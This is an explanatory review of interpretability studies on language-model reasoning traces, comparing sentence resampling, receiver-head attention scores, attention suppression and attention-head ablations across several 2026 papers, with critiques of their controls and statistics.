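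In one problem, a model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates 20 bits, from five digits of four bits each. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits. Sentence 13 of its reasoning is a plan to convert the number to decimal instead. That sentence sharply raises the chance of reaching the right answer, 19, although it contains no calculation and doesn't mention 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately at that point doesn't reveal the sentence's importance.

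### Receiver heads

The second measure in "Thought Anchors" uses attention weights. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread this attention fairly evenly, but some concentrated it on a few sentences. The researchers called these receiver heads and identified them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far larger than the rest.

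Receiver heads are fairly stable across problems, since heads with high kurtosis on one half of the problems tended to have it on the other half too (a correlation of 0.67). The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to favour the same sentences. The average correlation between pairs of these heads was 0.60, compared with 0.45 for random heads, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

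Receiver heads attended most to plans, uncertainty and self-checks, and least to calculations. This partly matches the resampling results, but self-checks scored low when the researchers measured their effect on the final answer.

Overall, the attention a sentence receives from receiver heads is only weakly correlated with its average effect on later sentences. Bogdan and colleagues estimated these effects with the same kind of resampling and found an average rank correlation of 0.22. In a typical trace, one ranking therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so the relationship is probably real, and random variation in the resampling may make it look weaker than it is. However, a sentence that affects later sentences does not necessarily affect the answer.

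A sentence's position also affects the score. Early sentences are favoured because the model has few others to attend to at that point in the trace, while late sentences benefit from being closer to everything that follows them. Bogdan and colleagues ignored attention between close neighbours but made no further correction. In exploratory checks, they found no sign that position undermined their findings.

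They argue for using the score anyway because it takes little extra compute. The model already computes attention weights, whereas resampling an average trace at every sentence takes around 14,400 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long. This is a reasonable argument for using receiver heads to decide which sentences to test first. But with a correlation of 0.22, someone who tested only the highest-scoring sentences would miss many influential ones.

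Others have used the score without that second step. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which looks for ways to make reasoning traces less useful for training copies of a model, picks out thought anchors by how much attention they get from receiver heads. That score alone doesn't establish that the selected sentences influence the reasoning.

### Suppressing attention to a sentence

For the third measure, Bogdan and colleagues intervened on the model by blocking all attention to one sentence, in every head of every layer. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed at each token of the later sentences. Because the text of the trace stayed the same, this measure excludes any effect the sentence had by changing what the model wrote next. Resampling includes that effect.

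In the base-16 example, sentence 12 introduces a check of the model's answer of 20 bits, and sentence 43 gives 19 bits instead. Blocking sentence 12 markedly affected sentence 43. Blocking sentence 43 affected sentence 65, a question about why the two answers differ. Blocking sentence 12 also affected sentence 66, which gives a possible explanation, that leading zeros don't count. These links trace how the model corrected itself, which the weights at the final token couldn't show.

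The effects of suppression correlated with the resampling results at 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences less than five apart. Receiver-head scores correlated with them at 0.19. Some disagreement is expected because the two interventions measure different kinds of effect. Suppression also puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and a blocked sentence may seem unimportant because a later one repeats its content. Suppression blocks every head at once, so it can show that one sentence depends on another but not which head made the connection.

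All three measures require written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute counts text-based reasoning among the properties of today's AI systems that may not last as the technology develops.

### Removing hundreds of heads

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether receiver heads matter by ablating them while the model attempted 32 maths problems, 16 times each. As a control, they ablated the same number of other heads in the same layers. The intact model got 64.1% right.

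| Heads removed | Share of all heads | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| 256 | 13% | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27% | 27.7% | 37.3% |

With 512 heads removed, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.02), so receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads. But most of the damage came from losing a quarter of the heads, regardless of which ones. Removing the control heads lowered the model's score by 26.8 points, almost three quarters of the 36.4 points it lost without the receiver heads.

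The control was also imperfect at this size. In some late layers, more than half of the heads counted as receiver heads, so there weren't enough others to remove. The researchers made up the number with the heads whose attention was least concentrated, so the two groups overlapped. The overlap may have made the difference look smaller than it is.

The model could lose 128 heads without a significant drop. Bogdan and colleagues suggest this is because its traces, which can reach 10,000 tokens or more, give it many chances to correct errors, but they did not test that explanation. Redundancy between heads or self-repair within each forward pass would have the same effect. The result gives little support to explaining an answer by one receiver head's attention, though it doesn't rule out that a particular head mattered for a particular problem.

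### When a dozen heads are enough

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) removed selected attention heads from a small model, which lowered its accuracy on 32 arithmetic word problems from 65.63% to 0%. Removing random heads instead lowered it to 37.5%.

The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers with 14 attention heads each. It had no special training in reasoning, so the researchers put a worked example in the prompt to make it write out its steps. They compared this with a prompt whose example gave only the answer. In both cases, the model's result came after the phrase "The answer is".

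Ordinary activation patching needs matching positions, and the run without reasoning has none that match the reasoning steps. Dura and colleagues got around this by moving activations from many positions to one:

1. They saved every head's output at every token of the written reasoning.
2. They inserted these outputs, one at a time, into the run without reasoning, at the point where the model is about to give its answer.
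3. They measured how close the next-token probabilities came to those in the run with reasoning.
4. They grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, and picked the three most effective heads for each group.
5. They merged the selections and patched all the chosen heads together.

Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect. Patching the chosen heads together reduced the average divergence between the two runs from 0.387 to 0.242 (the maximum is 0.69). Inserting random numbers into similarly selected heads gave a divergence of 0.402. The heads' outputs from the written reasoning therefore carried useful information, but patching them in closed less than half of the gap.

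For the ablation, the researchers zeroed the chosen heads while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. Each problem had its own set of 7 to 22 heads, with an average of 12.16, or about 3.6% of the model's 336 heads. Together the sets included 94 different heads, so the fall to 0% doesn't identify one group of a dozen heads that all reasoning depends on. The paper's pseudocode selects heads token by token, so it is also not entirely clear how many heads were zeroed at any one step.

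Several other details weaken the comparison with random heads. Dura and colleagues tested the heads on the same problem they had used to choose them. The random sets matched the chosen ones in number but not in layer, and about 95% of the chosen heads were in the middle and late layers. A stricter control used heads that had responded most usefully to random numbers. Removing those lowered accuracy to 12.5%, only four more correct answers than 0%. Some heads may simply be essential to the small model.

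The chosen heads weren't specific to written reasoning either. Removing them lowered accuracy on bare sums such as "14 + 312 =" from 34.38% to 9.38%, while removing random heads had no effect there. In the runs with reasoning, the model sometimes failed because it mixed in details of the worked example or never reached the phrase "The answer is", so a score of 0% doesn't reflect only failures of reasoning.

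### Why the two ablation results can't be compared

| | Bogdan and colleagues | Dura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 14 billion parameters, trained to reason | 0.5 billion parameters, prompted to reason |
| Problems | Competition maths | Word problems with one or two operations |
| How they chose heads | Concentrated attention | Effect of the heads' outputs on the answer |
| Heads removed | Up to 512 of 1,920, the same for every problem | About 12 of 336, different for each problem |
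| Control heads | From the same layers | From any layer |
| Accuracy before | 64.1% | 65.63% |
| Accuracy without chosen heads | 27.7% | 0% |
| Accuracy without control heads | 37.3% | 37.5% |

Comparing the two models directly in the last row would be misleading. Both ended up at almost the same accuracy after losing control heads, but the large model had lost 27% of its heads and the small one less than 4%. The small model was far more fragile, whichever heads the researchers removed. Its traces were probably also much shorter, so it had fewer chances to correct a mistake.

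The two methods of choosing heads add to the problem, because concentrated attention poorly predicts a head's effect on the output. To show which method finds the more important heads, an experiment would have to apply both to the same model, using the same problems and removing the same number of heads.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, chose heads in a third way, by tracking the length of each head's weighted sum of values at every generation step and analyzing how pairs of heads varied together. Some heads mostly carried information that other heads also carried, while others carried information available only from two heads jointly. In Google's Gemma3-12B, removing the heads that carried joint information lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks the most, removing random heads lowered it moderately, and removing the heads that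 carried shared information lowered it the least. Measurements that cover many steps and include the values can therefore help find heads that matter. However, the heads whose removal lowered accuracy the most tend to be in the middle layers, so their location may explain part of the difference.

### Heads that emerge in reasoning training

If reasoning training creates new attention heads for reasoning, those heads would be a natural place to look for an explanation of the model's answer. Training may change how heads attend. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the sentences that receiver heads attended to most got 1.8 times as much attention as in the base model given the same traces. Bogdan and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they found no such difference in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

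*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) followed all 32 heads of small models from the start of training as they learned to count things in long texts. A model that answered directly developed broad retrieval heads in its early layers, while a model that wrote out its steps developed more targeted retrieval heads in deeper layers. The paper's scores for these heads describe only where they attend.

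*Thinking Sparks!* looked for such changes in larger models. It used gradient-based estimates of patching effects to find one circuit in a model before reasoning training and another after it, and called a head "emergent" if it appeared only in the later circuit. The training adds no heads to the network, so an emergent head already existed before training, but the method had not selected it.

When a model was trained to imitate written solutions, many heads became part of the circuit, about half of them within the first 100 training steps, and most stayed. Training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, instead added and removed heads as the reward rose and fell, and only a small set remained at the end.

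Ablations give mixed evidence that these emergent heads do the reasoning. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing 5 to 10 of them lowered all four test scores. The score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, fell from 30.0% to 26.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the same procedure raised three of the four scores, including the 2024 AIME score, which rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. In the smaller model, removing heads selected using trivia questions brought every score to zero, so those heads mattered much more than the emergent ones.

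Changing the strength of a head's output can also raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another. Halving the output of heads that had emerged early in GRPO training lowered one model's score on the 2024 AIME from 13.3% to 3.3%, but raised its score on MATH, a broader set of competition problems, from 56% to 63%.

Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a separate reasoning stage. The circuits for the two modes largely overlapped, and the researchers found no heads that belonged only to the reasoning mode. Turning reasoning off brought in many additional heads. They then zeroed 5 to 10 of these, or halved their output, with reasoning still off:

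| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 80.0% | 73.3% | 89.1% | 63.1% | 93.8% |
| Reasoning off | 30.0% | 13.3% | 67.4% | 44.9% | 81.4% |
| Off, heads zeroed | 36.6% | 20.0% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 83.6% |
| Off, heads halved | 20.0% | 23.3% | 56.6% | 51.0% | 81.8% |

AMC is an easier maths competition than the AIME, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Zeroing the heads raised four scores and lowered one, while halving them raised three and lowered two. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, and zeroing the heads produced two more correct answers in each of the two years, which could easily be chance.

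*Thinking Sparks!* suggests that the extra heads add noise to a single attempt but help the model try different approaches over many attempts. In line with this, the intact model did slightly better than the altered ones on the 2024 AIME with up to 64 attempts per problem. Turning reasoning on had a much larger effect than any of these changes, raising the AIME scores by 50 to 60 points.

Some of these inconsistent results may come from how the researchers found emergent heads. They identified each circuit by contrasting typical openings of the two models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine". A circuit could therefore include a head that helps produce one style of opening but doesn't contribute to any of the thousands of tokens that follow.
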